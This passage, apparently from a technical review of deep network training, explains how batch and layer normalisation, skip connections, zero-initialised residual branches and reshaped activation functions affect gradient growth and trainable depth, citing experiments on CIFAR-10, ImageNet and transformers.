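Networks of 10 to 50 layers trained even though their gradients initially differed greatly between layers. Yang and colleagues recorded the first ten steps and found that a single step removed most of this difference, leaving the gradients similar across many layers. The lower layers had the largest gradients, so their weights grew the most, and larger weights have smaller gradients.

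In very deep networks this correction is too strong. If the first step is r times as long as the weight vector, the next is about r/(1 + r²) times as long as the updated weight vector, assuming the gradient at unit weight length has not changed. A layer whose first step is 1,000 times the length of its weights will therefore change by only about a thousandth in the second. This fits Yang and colleagues' observation that the lowest layers of their deepest networks hardly changed after the first step. Apart from numerical problems, they consider this the main reason training fails beyond 50 layers.

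### Staying close to linear

Yang and colleagues could train deeper networks by making the activation function more nearly linear. For tanh, a smaller γ keeps the signal near zero, where the curve is almost straight. For ReLU, a larger β makes most inputs positive, and ReLU passes positive inputs on unchanged. The next table applies the large-batch formula for χ₁ and the 16/ln χ₁ rule to some of these settings.

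| Activation and setting | χ₁ | Predicted depth limit |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, β = 0 | 1.467 | 42 layers |
| ReLU, β = 2 | 1.018 | about 900 |
| tanh, γ = 1 | 1.178 | about 100 |
| tanh, γ = 0.5 | 1.034 | about 480 |

These limits are too high for small batches, since even a linear network has a growth factor of 1.016 at B = 64. In the experiments, the trainable depth rose substantially as γ fell or β increased, in close agreement with the theory.

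Increasing ε to around 1 also stopped gradients from exploding and allowed very deep networks to train. But an ε that large is not negligible compared with the variance of the signal, so batch normalisation no longer fully cancels the weight scale, and σ_w² matters again.

### No ordered phase

Batch normalisation prevents different inputs from becoming alike as they pass through the layers, an effect that makes deep ordered networks slow to train. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2019), in *Order and Chaos*, analysed this with the neural tangent kernel, whose entries become alike in the ordered phase. A single batch normalisation layer after the last activation function removes the part of the signal that all examples share. Only the output bias can then shift all outputs together, so the part that the kernel's entries share depends only on the strength of that bias.

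This also suggests how normalisation can repair a defect that a better learning rate cannot. If earlier layers have shrunk the differences between inputs, normalisation restores them to full size by subtracting the common pattern and rescaling, unless rounding has already erased them. With normalisation in every layer, the differences never become small enough for rounding to erase.

Jacot and colleagues nevertheless repeat the claim that very deep fully connected networks must be at the edge of chaos to train. But they also suggest moving networks slightly into the chaotic phase, because the kernel can still have a large common part at the edge.

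The position of the normalisation layer affects how much of the common signal remains. Normalising before a ReLU leaves the positive average of the ReLU's outputs in place. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) found in *Where You Place the Norm Matters* that untrained networks that normalise before the ReLU often assign most inputs to one class, while those that normalise after it split inputs roughly evenly between classes. In their experiments without normalisation, networks that started out strongly favouring one class learned the classes at different speeds.

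### Avoiding the explosion with orthogonal weights

The result that gradients always explode assumes Gaussian weights. In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023) constructed a network with batch normalisation and proved that its gradients do not explode. The network has random orthogonal weight matrices and linear activations, and the batch size equals the network's width. The examples in each batch must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The proof also uses a simplified batch normalisation that does not subtract the mean.

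Under these conditions, each layer makes the signals of different examples more nearly perpendicular. Once they are exactly perpendicular and of equal length, an orthogonal matrix only rotates them and normalisation leaves them unchanged. The signals approach this state exponentially fast with depth, so the total growth of the gradient stays finite however many layers the network has. The bound on the average logarithm of the gradient rules out exponential growth with depth, but it contains the fifth power of the width, which makes it far too loose to predict the gradient's actual size.

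When Meterez and colleagues broke the condition on the batch by repeating an image within it, gradients exploded again. They found that ordinary batches from MNIST and CIFAR-10 usually meet the condition.

Nonlinear activations disturb the perpendicular arrangement in every layer. To keep the total growth bounded for tanh and sine, Meterez and colleagues multiplied the input to the activation function by a factor that decreases from layer to layer. With standard batch normalisation, a width of 100 and batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images, training accuracy then depended little on depth in tests that included a 1,000-layer tanh network. The nonlinear networks were much more accurate than the linear ones, so they had not simply become linear.

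### Sensitivity in the worst case and in typical cases

*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that normalisation makes deep networks exponentially less sensitive. The paper derives an upper limit on how much a small change in the input can change the output. Each batch normalisation layer lowers this limit when the signals entering it have a large variance. In a trained ResNet18, an image network with skip connections, the standard deviations in 20 such layers gave a combined reduction factor of about 10⁻²⁵.

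This is consistent with gradients growing at initialisation. Than treats μ and σ as fixed, while Yang and colleagues include their dependence on the batch. The variances are also small at He initialisation and become large only during training. Part of the later reduction offsets larger weights, since multiplying the weights by c also multiplies σ by c.

*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that the worst-case sensitivity can grow exponentially with depth, even with orthogonal weights and linear activations. The proof compares a batch of linearly dependent examples with a nearby batch whose examples are only just independent. With suitably chosen weights, normalisation enlarges the small independent part until the outputs are far apart. The same construction makes the output extremely sensitive to small changes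 in the first layer's weights.

Such cases are rare, however. For random small changes to the input, Soleymani and colleagues found almost no growth with depth, even at the 95th percentile. This fits Meterez and colleagues' result that gradients in their networks stay bounded for ordinary batches but not for linearly dependent ones. Typical gradients are more informative about trainability than worst-case gradients.

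### Freedom in scale, limits on depth

Batch normalisation removes the need for a critical weight variance in fully connected ReLU networks of up to about 50 layers. Any ordinary variance gives the same function at initialisation, and its remaining effect on the learning rate is small enough for a normal search to cover. Under the 2016 rule, a plain 50-layer network with random biases would need a χ₁ of at least 0.89, which excludes much of the ordered phase.

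At greater depths, batch normalisation with standard settings can be a disadvantage. The 2016 experiments included trainable tanh networks with hundreds of layers and no normalisation, all close to the critical line. A normalised ReLU network cannot reach that line by changing σ_w². It needs an activation function closer to linear or, in the special construction of Meterez and colleagues, orthogonal weights.

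The 50-layer limit may be partly due to the learning rate, since separate rates for each layer helped Philipp and colleagues' normalised tanh network so much. Still, the failures support the idea behind the 2016 claim, that a very deep network needs a χ₁ close to 1, although the weight variance no longer controls χ₁ in a normalised network. By the 16/ln χ₁ rule, a normalised network with 100 layers needs a χ₁ below about 1.17, and one with 300 layers needs a χ₁ below about 1.05.

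## Normalisation combined with skip connections

Plain networks with batch normalisation stopped training beyond about 50 layers because their gradients exploded at every weight variance. Skip connections largely remove this depth limit. If the normalisation layers are also well placed, networks hundreds of layers deep train from a wide range of initialisation scales. Networks become more sensitive to their initialisation scale as depth grows when these layers are misplaced.

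### The identity path

A residual network is a chain of blocks that each add something to their input instead of replacing it. Block l computes

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + β f(hₗ₋₁)

The function f, called the residual branch, is a short stack of weight matrices and activation functions. The branch scale β is usually 1. The skip connection carries hₗ₋₁ forward unchanged, and the running sum h is called the residual stream.

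The matrix of derivatives of one block is I + βJ, where I is the identity matrix and J belongs to the branch. If the branch ends in random weights with mean zero, the cross terms average out, and each block multiplies the mean squared gradient by

1 + β²χ_branch

where χ_branch is the factor χ₁ that the branch would have on its own. This is never below 1, so gradients cannot vanish. In a plain network with χ₁ = 0.5, the squared gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰ over 100 layers. With skip connections it grows instead, by a factor of 1.5 per block or about 4 × 10¹⁷ over 100 blocks. The identity path solves the problem of the ordered phase but can leave an explosion in its place.

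### Residual networks without normalisation

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, worked out how fast this explosion is for different activation functions. For tanh it is slower than exponential. Each block adds a bounded amount to the stream, so the signal size grows in proportion to depth. More and more neurons then saturate, and the mean squared slope E[φ′²] falls as 1/√l. In a block with one weight matrix before the tanh and none after it, the squared gradient grows over L blocks roughly as

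exp(1.06 σ_w √L)

Making the network four times as deep therefore doubles the exponent, whereas the same change would quadruple it in a plain chaotic network. The correlation between two inputs also approaches its final value only as a power of depth.

The starting variance still mattered. Yang and Schoenholz trained tanh residual networks on MNIST over a grid of depths and weight variances. The largest variance that gave the best test accuracy was about 170/L, where L is the number of residual blocks, or 1.7 for 100 blocks and 0.85 for 200. This scaling keeps σ_w√L constant, and with it the predicted growth of the gradient. A rule such as Glorot's or He's cannot follow it because the variance it sets does not depend on depth. In these networks, the upper limit of the good region moves towards zero as depth increases, while in plain networks the good region is a strip that narrows around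 a fixed line.

With ReLU, the signal grows exponentially towards the output and its gradient grows exponentially towards the input, both by a factor of 1 + σ_v²σ_w²/2 per block, where σ_v² is the variance of a second weight matrix after the ReLU. With σ_w² = 1.69 and σ_v² = 1.5, the numbers overflowed after about 100 layers. Yet the gradients with respect to the weights were the same size in every layer, because each is the product of the forward and backward signals, which grow in opposite directions. Test accuracy was highest just short of the overflow, where the gradient explosion was close to its largest. The size of the backward signal was therefore a poor guide to whether these networks could be trained, and the limit was the range of numbers the computer could store.

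### Layer normalisation and a skip of strength 1

Layer normalisation prevents both kinds of growth from becoming exponential. Doshi and colleagues analysed networks that normalise the signal before each activation function and multiply the skip connection by a strength μ:

hₗ₊₁ = W φ(LN(hₗ)) + b + μhₗ

The activation function always receives values of variance 1, so its average output no longer depends on depth. With z a standard Gaussian variable, the signal size q and the gradient factor χ become

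qₗ₊₁ = μ²qₗ + B and χₗ = μ² + A/qₗ

where A = σ_w² E[φ′(z)²] and B = σ_w² E[φ(z)²] + σ_b².

Without a skip connection (μ = 0), q equals B and the factor is A/B. For tanh without biases, this is 1.18, the same as for batch normalisation with large batches. For ReLU without biases, it is exactly 1 at every weight variance, compared with 1.47 for batch normalisation. The ReLU values differ because layer normalisation, unlike batch normalisation, does not remove the positive average that all examples share after a ReLU.

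If μ is between 0 and 1, q settles at B/(1 − μ²), and the factor becomes a weighted average of A/B and 1:

χ = (1 − μ²) A/B + μ²

For tanh without biases, setting μ = 0.9 reduces the squared gradient's growth factor per layer from 1.18 to 1.03. At μ = 1, q never settles but grows by B in every layer, so the factor at layer l is about 1 + A/(Bl) and the squared gradient grows only as depth to the power A/B. Over 1,000 layers, the squared gradient for tanh grows about 3,000-fold, compared with more than 10¹⁴-fold at μ = 0.9. The two variances affect the exponent A/B, but no choice of them makes the growth exponential, so Doshi and colleagues call this architecture critical for any initialisation.

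They tested the result on Fashion-MNIST with networks of 50 layers and width 500, trained for ten epochs with SGD at learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 1. With layer normalisation and μ = 1, the networks trained across the whole range of variances, up to about 5 for σ_w² and 2 for σ_b². A second experiment, which isolates the skip connection better, used the MLP-Mixer, an image network built from fully connected layers. It had 100 blocks in all but one of the runs and layer normalisation throughout. On CIFAR-10, networks with μ = 1 trained well from various starting scales, while those with μ = 0.5 trained well only close to the critical line. Each used the best of six learning rates, so a poor shared rate does not explain the difference.

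The proof takes the width to infinity. Criticality here concerns only the average size of the gradient, which can hide large differences between directions.

### Effective rank

Everett measured these differences in residual ReLU networks. The matrix of derivatives of the final signal with respect to the first one has singular values s₁, s₂, …, which give the factors by which it stretches different directions. If pₖ is each value's share of their sum, the effective rank is

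exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

This equals the width d if the matrix stretches all directions equally, and 1 if it maps all but one direction to zero. Dividing by d gives a value between 1/d and 1.

A random Gaussian matrix stretches some directions more than others, and ReLU sets the outputs of about half of the neurons to zero. Stacking many such layers compounds the unevenness, even if χ₁ is exactly 1. Only special designs avoid this, such as orthogonal weights with an activation function whose slope stays close to 1 in magnitude. A skip connection adds the identity matrix, which has full rank. When Everett placed a skip around every fourth block of a 48-block network, the rank fell from block to block and recovered at each skip.

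How much rank survives depends on the size of the branch's contribution relative to the skip's. In Everett's networks, weights have standard deviation α/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so α² is the weight variance σ_w² of the earlier sections. When the stream has size 1, the branch-to-skip ratio for a branch with M weight matrices is βα^M, apart from a constant factor for the activation function.

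### Why Pre-Norm and Post-Norm differ

Two common designs put the normalisation layer in different places:

Pre-Norm: hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + β f(Norm(hₗ₋₁))

Post-Norm: hₗ = Norm(hₗ₋₁ + β f(hₗ₋₁))

The original transformer used Post-Norm, but most current language models use Pre-Norm. Doshi and colleagues' networks with μ = 1 also follow the Pre-Norm pattern.

Under Pre-Norm, nothing rescales the stream itself. Every branch receives an input of fixed size and adds an output of fixed size, nearly perpendicular to what is already there. The mean square of the stream therefore grows linearly with depth, as 1 + (βα^M)²l/2 for ReLU. The normalisation layer divides by the size of the stream, and the branch's derivative shrinks with it. At block l, the ratio is

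βα^M / √(1 + (βα^M)²(l − 1)/2)

Post-Norm rescales the stream to size 1 after every block, so the ratio stays at βα^M. The next table gives the ratios for β = 1 and two weight matrices per branch.

| α | Post-Norm, every block | Pre-Norm, block 1 | Pre-Norm, block 100 | Pre-Norm, block 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

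Deep in a Pre-Norm network, the ratio tends to √(2/l) whatever the starting scale. Larger weights produce larger branch outputs, but these outputs also make up the stream whose scale later layers divide by, so the weight scale cancels. This cancellation takes several blocks, and the first few remain sensitive to α, whereas batch normalisation after every weight matrix cancels the scale within a single layer.

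### The combination βα^M√L

The product of all the block matrices, (I + βJ_L) … (I + βJ₁), expands into 2^L terms. Each of these follows a path that takes the skip at some blocks and the branch at others. About L^k/k! of the paths pass through exactly k branches, and under Post-Norm each has a relative size of (βα^M)^k. The weights of different blocks are independent, so these terms point in nearly unrelated directions and their squares add. Together, the paths through k branches have size

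√(L^k/k!) (βα^M)^k = (βα^M√L)^k / √(k!)

Every term depends on depth and starting scale only through βα^M√L. The rank starts to fall when this quantity is around 1, because paths through the branches then become as large as the path that uses only skip connections.

For Pre-Norm, the sum of the squared ratios over all blocks replaces (βα^M)²L. The sum comes to 2 ln(1 + (βα^M)²L/2), which also depends only on (βα^M)²L but grows far more slowly. At α = 1 and 384 blocks, it is about 10.5, compared with 384 for Post-Norm. This difference is why the rank of a Post-Norm network collapses towards zero while that of a Pre-Norm network roughly levels off.

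The argument does not give the rank itself, so Everett measured it. To keep the rank fixed, βα^M had to fall as depth to the power of −0.49 to −0.52 for Post-Norm and −0.46 to −0.57 for Pre-Norm, close to the predicted −0.5. For a Post-Norm network with two matrices per branch and β = 1, this means reducing σ_w² in proportion to 1/√L. The starting scale must still suit the depth, but this requirement is weaker than the 1/L that Yang and Schoenholz found for tanh without normalisation. Setting β = 1/√L instead keeps the combination constant at any depth.

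### Training on CIFAR-10

Everett then trained both designs on CIFAR-10 with up to 384 blocks of width 256. Each branch had two weight matrices with a ReLU between them, and β was 1. For every starting scale and depth, Everett tried Adam learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² and kept the best test accuracy. The table shows the largest learning rate at which a network reached at least 40 per cent accuracy (guessing gives 10 per cent). A dash means that none of the rates tried reached 40 per cent.

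| Placement and α | 12 blocks | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm, every α | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Post-Norm, 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Post-Norm, 1 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | – | – |
| Post-Norm, 2 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | – | – | – |
| Post-Norm, 4 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | – | – | – |

Pre-Norm networks trained at every depth, scale and learning rate in the grid. The weight variance σ_w² ranged from 0.25 to 16, and a plain network of 100 layers or more would have trained in only a small part of that range.

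In Post-Norm networks, lowering the learning rate made up for greater depth, up to a point. At α = 0.5, the largest workable rate fell about 300-fold between 12 and 384 blocks, but the best accuracy never dropped below 50 per cent. At α = 1, lowering the rate worked up to 96 blocks, but the best accuracy fell to 18 per cent with 192 blocks and to chance with 384. A 48-block network trained well from α = 1 at a rate of 0.0003 but not at 0.001, so testing only the higher rate would have wrongly suggested that it could not train from α = 1.

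Everett attributes the final failures to the loss of rank. Accuracy was close to chance where the effective rank had fallen to 1 or 2 per cent of the width. Where the collapse was milder, accuracy fell by several percentage points. In the Pre-Norm networks, the rank stayed above 20 per cent of the width.

The 384-block network may have failed at α = 1 because the search did not include a low enough learning rate. The largest workable rate fell by a factor of about three with each doubling of depth. If this trend had continued, the network would have needed a rate of about 10⁻⁵, below the lowest one tested. By the same trend, the 192-block network should have been able to train at 3 × 10⁻⁵, which the search included, so its failure is better evidence of a defect that a lower rate cannot fix. But each point in the grid had only one network per learning rate.

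The combination βα^M√L also does not predict by itself where training fails. It is about 14 for the 192-block network that failed at α = 1, and about 111 for the 48-block network that trained at α = 4. The path argument assumes that each branch contributes less than the skip. At α = 4 the branch is 16 times as strong, so the skip contributes little and the network behaves much like a plain one with normalisation. Increasing the weights further then changes little, which fits the similar depth limits at α = 2 and α = 4.

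CIFAR-10 is also a weak test of whether depth helps. The Pre-Norm networks reached about 55 per cent accuracy at every depth, and Everett notes that even a shallow network reaches the best accuracy this architecture can achieve on the task. The grid therefore shows only whether a network trains at all, and a 384-block network that used only its first few blocks would count as trained.

### The same loss of rank without normalisation

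Networks with skip connections and no normalisation lost rank at the same rate as Post-Norm networks. This comparison is the best evidence that the placement of the normalisation layer matters, not just its presence.

For ReLU the match is almost exact because the output of a bias-free ReLU branch grows in proportion to its input, so rescaling the input does not change the branch's derivative. Without normalisation the stream grows, but the branch outputs grow with it, so the branch-to-skip ratio stays at βα^M. The stream also has the same direction as in a Post-Norm network with the same weights, and differs only in length.

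Normalisation makes the output insensitive to the length of its input, so its derivative removes one direction from the gradient. Some researchers had suspected that hundreds of such removals cause the collapse in rank in Post-Norm networks. Everett tested this by treating the normalising factor as a constant in the backward pass, which keeps the rescaling but removes no direction. The rank changed by at most 0.4 per cent of the width. Normalisation after the addition therefore does not cause the collapse, though it does not prevent it either.

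Placing the normalisation layer at the end of the branch, before the addition, worked nearly as well as Pre-Norm. The rank levelled off slightly lower, and accuracy stayed near 55 per cent across the grid. Both placements leave the skip path unnormalised and let the residual stream grow larger than the branch outputs.

Normalisation still has the separate function of controlling the size of the signal. In Everett's unnormalised networks at α = 1, the residual stream grew exponentially, by a factor of about 500 million over 100 blocks. These networks failed to train by about that depth, even at the best of six learning rates. In networks with one matrix per branch, the stream grew twice as fast and training failed by about 50 blocks. With Pre-Norm, both kinds of network trained at depths of up to 1,000 blocks.

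This last experiment is also evidence that not every loss of rank prevents training. With one matrix per branch, each ReLU adds a positive average in the same direction, and these averages accumulate in the stream. At initialisation, the signals for different images had collapsed to an effective rank of about two. With Pre-Norm, these networks still came within a percentage point of the two-matrix ones at every depth. The rank of the signals across images differs from the rank of the derivatives, and on CIFAR-10 only a loss of rank in the derivatives was associated with failure.

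### What Adam adds

Everett trained with Adam, which removes another way the starting scale could affect training. With SGD, a layer's update is proportional to the size of its input and to the size of the gradient arriving from above, and both can depend on the weights. Normalisation holds the input size fixed, and Adam largely cancels the effect of the gradient size. Haas and colleagues describe how, in multilayer networks trained with SGD, exploding gradients cause large updates, which make the next gradients larger still. They report that with Adam, exploding activations do not affect the size of the updates.

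A rough calculation shows that the initial scale has little remaining effect. In a layer with 256 normalised inputs, one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.001 changes each pre-activation by at most about 0.2, whatever the starting variance. The pre-activation has a typical size of α, so the relative change is up to 40 per cent at α = 0.5 and 5 per cent at α = 4. This eightfold difference is small compared with the 300-fold range of learning rates that worked for Pre-Norm.

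The same reasoning does not apply to Post-Norm, because Adam can equalise the size of the updates but cannot restore directions that the branches have flattened on the way to the output.

Normalisation can also replace some of the protection that a cross-entropy loss gives against large outputs. Haas and colleagues trained eight-layer networks with a squared-error loss and applied layer normalisation to the outputs. With SGD, the largest workable learning rate was then inversely proportional to the square root of the width, as it is with cross-entropy, instead of to the width itself.

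### Deep blocks that do little

The decaying ratio that makes Pre-Norm networks easy to train also makes their later blocks weak. At block 384, the branch contributes about 7 per cent as much as the skip, so the block barely changes its input. In a 48-block network at α = 1, paths through only three branches made the largest contribution to the derivative. With β = 1/√L, the largest contribution came from the path that bypasses every branch. Everett compares such a network to an ensemble of shallow networks whose outputs are added together, rather than a deep network in which each layer builds on the one before.

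Trained language models show signs of the same weakness. Everett cites work from 2025 which found that removing a single deep layer from a Pre-Norm model barely harms it. In pretrained GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, Everett found that the stream grew faster with depth than at initialisation, mostly in the last blocks, so the ratio there was even smaller. Training also made the branches of different blocks somewhat alike. Their average cosine similarity rose from practically zero at initialisation to 0.18 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger one.

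How much this hurts performance depends on the task. Many leading language models keep β = 1 and don't shrink their branches further, which Everett takes as a sign that stronger branches are useful. An ensemble of shallow paths seems to predict the next word well. But on artificial problems that require several steps of reasoning, deeper transformers have outperformed shallower, wider ones with at least as many parameters.

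## Deep networks trained without normalisation

Without normalisation, Everett's residual networks failed by about 100 blocks. Better starting weights can prevent this, for example by starting every residual branch at or near zero so that only the skip path carries the signal at first. Another approach removes the skip connections as well as normalisation, and reshapes the activation function so that a plain network preserves the similarities between inputs over its full depth. Some recent transformers replace each normalisation layer with a bounded function, which makes them more sensitive to the starting weights than normalised transformers are.

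### Starting residual branches at zero

Under He's rule, the output of a residual branch has about the same variance as its input, so the variance of the stream doubles at every block. In *Fixup Initialization*, Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) asked how small the branches must be for one SGD step to change the network's output by an amount independent of depth.

They represent a branch with m weight layers by a product of m numbers, a₁a₂…aₘx. The derivative of this product with respect to aⱼ is x times all the other factors. SGD changes aⱼ by the learning rate η times that derivative, and the effect on the output contains the derivative once more. One step therefore changes the output in proportion to

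η (x Πᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ)²

The changes from all L branches point in nearly the same direction and add up, so each should be about η/L. Fixup achieves this by setting the last layer of every branch to zero and multiplying the standard weights in the other m − 1 layers by

L^(−1/(2m−2))

Fixup's depth-dependent factor is 0.1 for a network with 100 branches of two layers each, so the first layer of each branch gets a hundredth of the weight variance used in He initialisation. Fixup also sets the classification layer to zero and adds a few trainable biases and multipliers. In ablation tests, the depth-dependent factor was necessary and sufficient for training extremely deep networks, and the other changes improved the results.

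In *ReZero is All You Need*, Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020) use a simpler rule. They make the branch scale β in each block trainable and start it at zero. The weights inside the branches receive no gradient until β has moved away from zero, so at first only the branch scales change. A chain of L single neurons that share one weight w illustrates the benefit. For an input x, its output is (1 + βw)ᴸx. With β = 1 and w = 1, the signal doubles in every layer and the usable learning rate falls exponentially with depth, whereas if β starts at zero, the learning rate falls only as a power of depth.

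Both methods meet the criticality condition by design, through the skip path. When a branch outputs zero, the gradient factor 1 + β²χ_branch is exactly 1, whatever the weight variance inside the branch. The blocks also pass on every direction equally, which is a stronger property than an average factor of 1. Fixup's weight scale still depends on depth, but this is to limit the size of the updates.

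### Depth and accuracy with zeroed branches

Zhang, Dauphin and Ma trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.1, the default for networks with batch normalisation. Networks initialised with Fixup matched the test accuracy of networks with batch normalisation at every depth up to 10,000 layers. Networks initialised with two other methods, which control the size of the signal but not the combined size of the updates, could not train at this rate beyond 100 layers.

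The full training runs used shallower networks. With 110 layers on CIFAR-10, the test error was 6.61 per cent with batch normalisation, 7.24 per cent with Fixup and 7.78 per cent with Glorot's rule and no normalisation. The network with Glorot's rule failed to train even at a tenth of the usual maximum learning rate, and needed a lower rate and more epochs. At this depth, careful initialisation made training much faster but was not necessary.

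On ImageNet, a 50-layer network had an error of 31.5 per cent with Glorot's rule, 27.6 with Fixup and 23.6 with batch normalisation. Fixup had a lower training error than batch normalisation, so the remaining gap came from overfitting. Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images, reduced the error to 24.0 per cent with Fixup and 23.3 with batch normalisation. In translation models, where dropout already limited overfitting, Fixup matched or slightly outperformed layer normalisation.

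Bachlechner and colleagues also reached 10,000 layers, in fully connected ReLU networks that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set. They used Adagrad, an optimiser that, like RMSProp, adapts the step size for each weight. Their transformers, which they trained on Wikipedia text with the optimiser LAMB, allow a more useful comparison because one version started with β = 1:

| Transformer | 12 layers: steps to a set loss | 64 layers |
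|---|---|---|
| Post-Norm, with learning-rate warm-up | 13,690 | diverged |
| Pre-Norm | 17,765 | not tested |
| No normalisation, β = 1 | 14,506 | diverged |
| No normalisation, β = 0 | 8,800 | trained |

At 12 layers, the starting value of β affected only how fast the network trained, but at 64 layers it determined whether the network trained at all. A 128-layer version with β = 0 also trained and performed slightly better than the 64-layer one. But Bachlechner and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for the deep models, so the version with β = 1 might have trained with a lower one. They also compared the deep models only with Post-Norm, the weaker placement at large depth. Their image networks kept batch normalisation, so they are not evidence about removing normalisation.

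### Preserving similarities across the whole network

A plain network has no skip connections, and even with χ₁ = 1, its layers together can send almost all pairs of inputs to nearly the same output correlation. In *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) therefore set conditions on C, the combined map across all layers from the correlation between two inputs to the correlation between their outputs.

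Their method, Deep Kernel Shaping (DKS), requires that C(0) = 0 and that the slope C′(1) equals a constant ζ, usually 1.5. Together these keep C close to the identity, so the network passes on similarities almost unchanged. Two further conditions hold the signal size at 1 and stop small errors in it from growing. To meet all four, DKS replaces the activation function φ(x) by

γ(φ(ax + b) + d)

and calculates the constants γ, a, b and d from the network's depth and structure before training. The weights and biases next to the activation function could absorb these constants, so the network can still represent the same functions. DKS is in effect a more flexible initialisation, with four adjustable numbers instead of two variances.

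In a plain network of L layers, the slope of the combined map is χ₁ᴸ, so DKS sets

χ₁ = ζ^(1/L)

With L = 100 layers and ζ = 1.5, χ₁ is 1.004, so DKS networks start slightly inside the chaotic phase. Their distance from the critical line shrinks as 1/L. They cannot start exactly on the line, because only a linear network has a map with C(0) = 0 and C′(1) = 1.

The exact value of ζ matters little. Martens and colleagues found that 100-layer networks trained at competitive speeds with ζ = 1.01 and ζ = 100, but much more slowly with ζ = 1.001 and ζ = 10,000. In a plain network, the two large values correspond to χ₁ = 1.047 and χ₁ = 1.096. These networks are therefore 4.6 and 9.2 times as deep as the gradient depth 1/ln χ₁, respectively, so training slows down at roughly the distance from the critical line that the 2016 factor of 6 would suggest. At ζ = 1.001, training is slow instead because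 the activation functions are so close to linear that the weights must change a great deal before the network can compute a nonlinear function.

### Tailored rectifiers

DKS does not fully suit ReLU, because scaling ReLU's input has the same effect as scaling its output, which leaves DKS too few constants to adjust. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, solved this by using the leaky ReLU. They keep χ₁ at exactly 1 and choose the slope α for negative inputs so that the network's outputs for two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.9 or 0.95. In a 100-layer plain network, ReLU gives a correlation of 0.996. To lower it to 0.9, their formula gives a slope of about 0.57, compared with Caesar's 0.74 for much narrower networks of similar depth.

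The leaky ReLU can be written as αx + (1 − α)ReLU(x), where the αx term acts as a weak skip connection inside each activation function. Zhang, Botev and Martens prove that a plain network with this function has the same correlation map as a residual network with suitably weighted skips.

They compared these designs on ImageNet, trying five learning rates for each optimiser. One optimiser was K-FAC, which uses an estimate of the loss's curvature to speed up learning in directions where it is slow. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent after 90 epochs.

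| Network | 50 layers, K-FAC | 50 layers, SGD | 101 layers, K-FAC | 101 layers, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips and batch normalisation | 76.4 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Skips, tailored rectifier | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| Plain, tailored rectifier | 74.6 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 70.0 |
| Plain, DKS with softplus (a smooth ReLU) | 74.3 | 71.8 | 73.9 | 68.3 |
| Plain, ReLU at its critical point | 72.6 | 63.7 | 71.8 | 41.6 |
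| Plain, tanh on its critical line | 70.6 | 55.7 | 69.2 | 54.0 |
| Batch normalisation, no skips | 72.8 | 72.6 | 67.6 | 43.4 |
| Layer normalisation, no skips | 72.7 | 58.1 | 72.0 | 28.6 |

The ordinary and tailored ReLU networks both have χ₁ = 1, yet with 101 layers and SGD their accuracies differ by 28 points. Criticality is therefore not enough for good results at this depth. With K-FAC the difference is only 2.4 points, so a stronger optimiser can recover much of the accuracy lost to a poor correlation map. This fits the kernel theory, in which such a map makes some directions slow to learn.

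Plain networks still needed K-FAC or longer training to approach the normalised baseline. After 180 epochs with K-FAC, the tailored 50-layer network reached 76.0 per cent accuracy, against 76.6 for the standard residual network, and the 101-layer one reached 75.9, against 77.6. In a separate test at 50 layers, SGD matched K-FAC but needed just over twice as many epochs. On CIFAR-10 with K-FAC, the accuracy of tailored networks hardly changed between 100 and 304 layers, while that of ordinary critical ReLU networks fell sharply.

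A network can learn part of the correction during training. When Zhang, Botev and Martens trained the 101-layer network with SGD and a trainable slope, it reached 54.3 per cent accuracy when the slope started at 0 and 66.3 per cent when it started at 0.25. Both results are better than the 41.6 per cent with a fixed ReLU but below the 70.0 per cent with the calculated slope.

All the plain networks in the table started on or very near the critical line. The comparison therefore shows what a network needs besides criticality, but not whether a plain network could train without it.

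### Bounded functions in place of layer normalisation

Dynamic Tanh (DyT) and Dynamic erf (Derf) replace each layer normalisation in a Pre-Norm transformer with tanh(ah) or erf(ah), applied separately to each element h of the input. The trainable parameter a sets how quickly the function levels off. Like normalisation, these functions limit the size of the input to each residual branch, but they do not divide by the size of the residual stream.

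Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, used the averaged partial Jacobian norm to calculate how this difference affects gradients. This norm is the mean squared derivative of the signal in a later layer with respect to the signal in an earlier one, averaged over random starting weights. It measures how much the squared gradient grows between the two layers, so for neighbouring layers it plays the role of χ₁.

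A transformer block contains an attention layer and a small fully connected network. Let A be the amount that the fully connected part adds to the mean square of the stream when its input has size 1, and V the amount that attention adds. With layer normalisation, the squared gradient grows as a power of depth, as in the attention-free networks of Doshi and colleagues. Over B blocks, the growth is approximately

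B^ζ, with ζ = A/(A + V)

(This ζ is unrelated to the constant in DKS.) With tanh or erf, the growth is faster and follows the same kind of law that Yang and Schoenholz found in tanh residual networks. Over B blocks, it is approximately

exp(√(B/λ))

where λ depends on a and the weight variances. Alekseev calls this regime subcritical.

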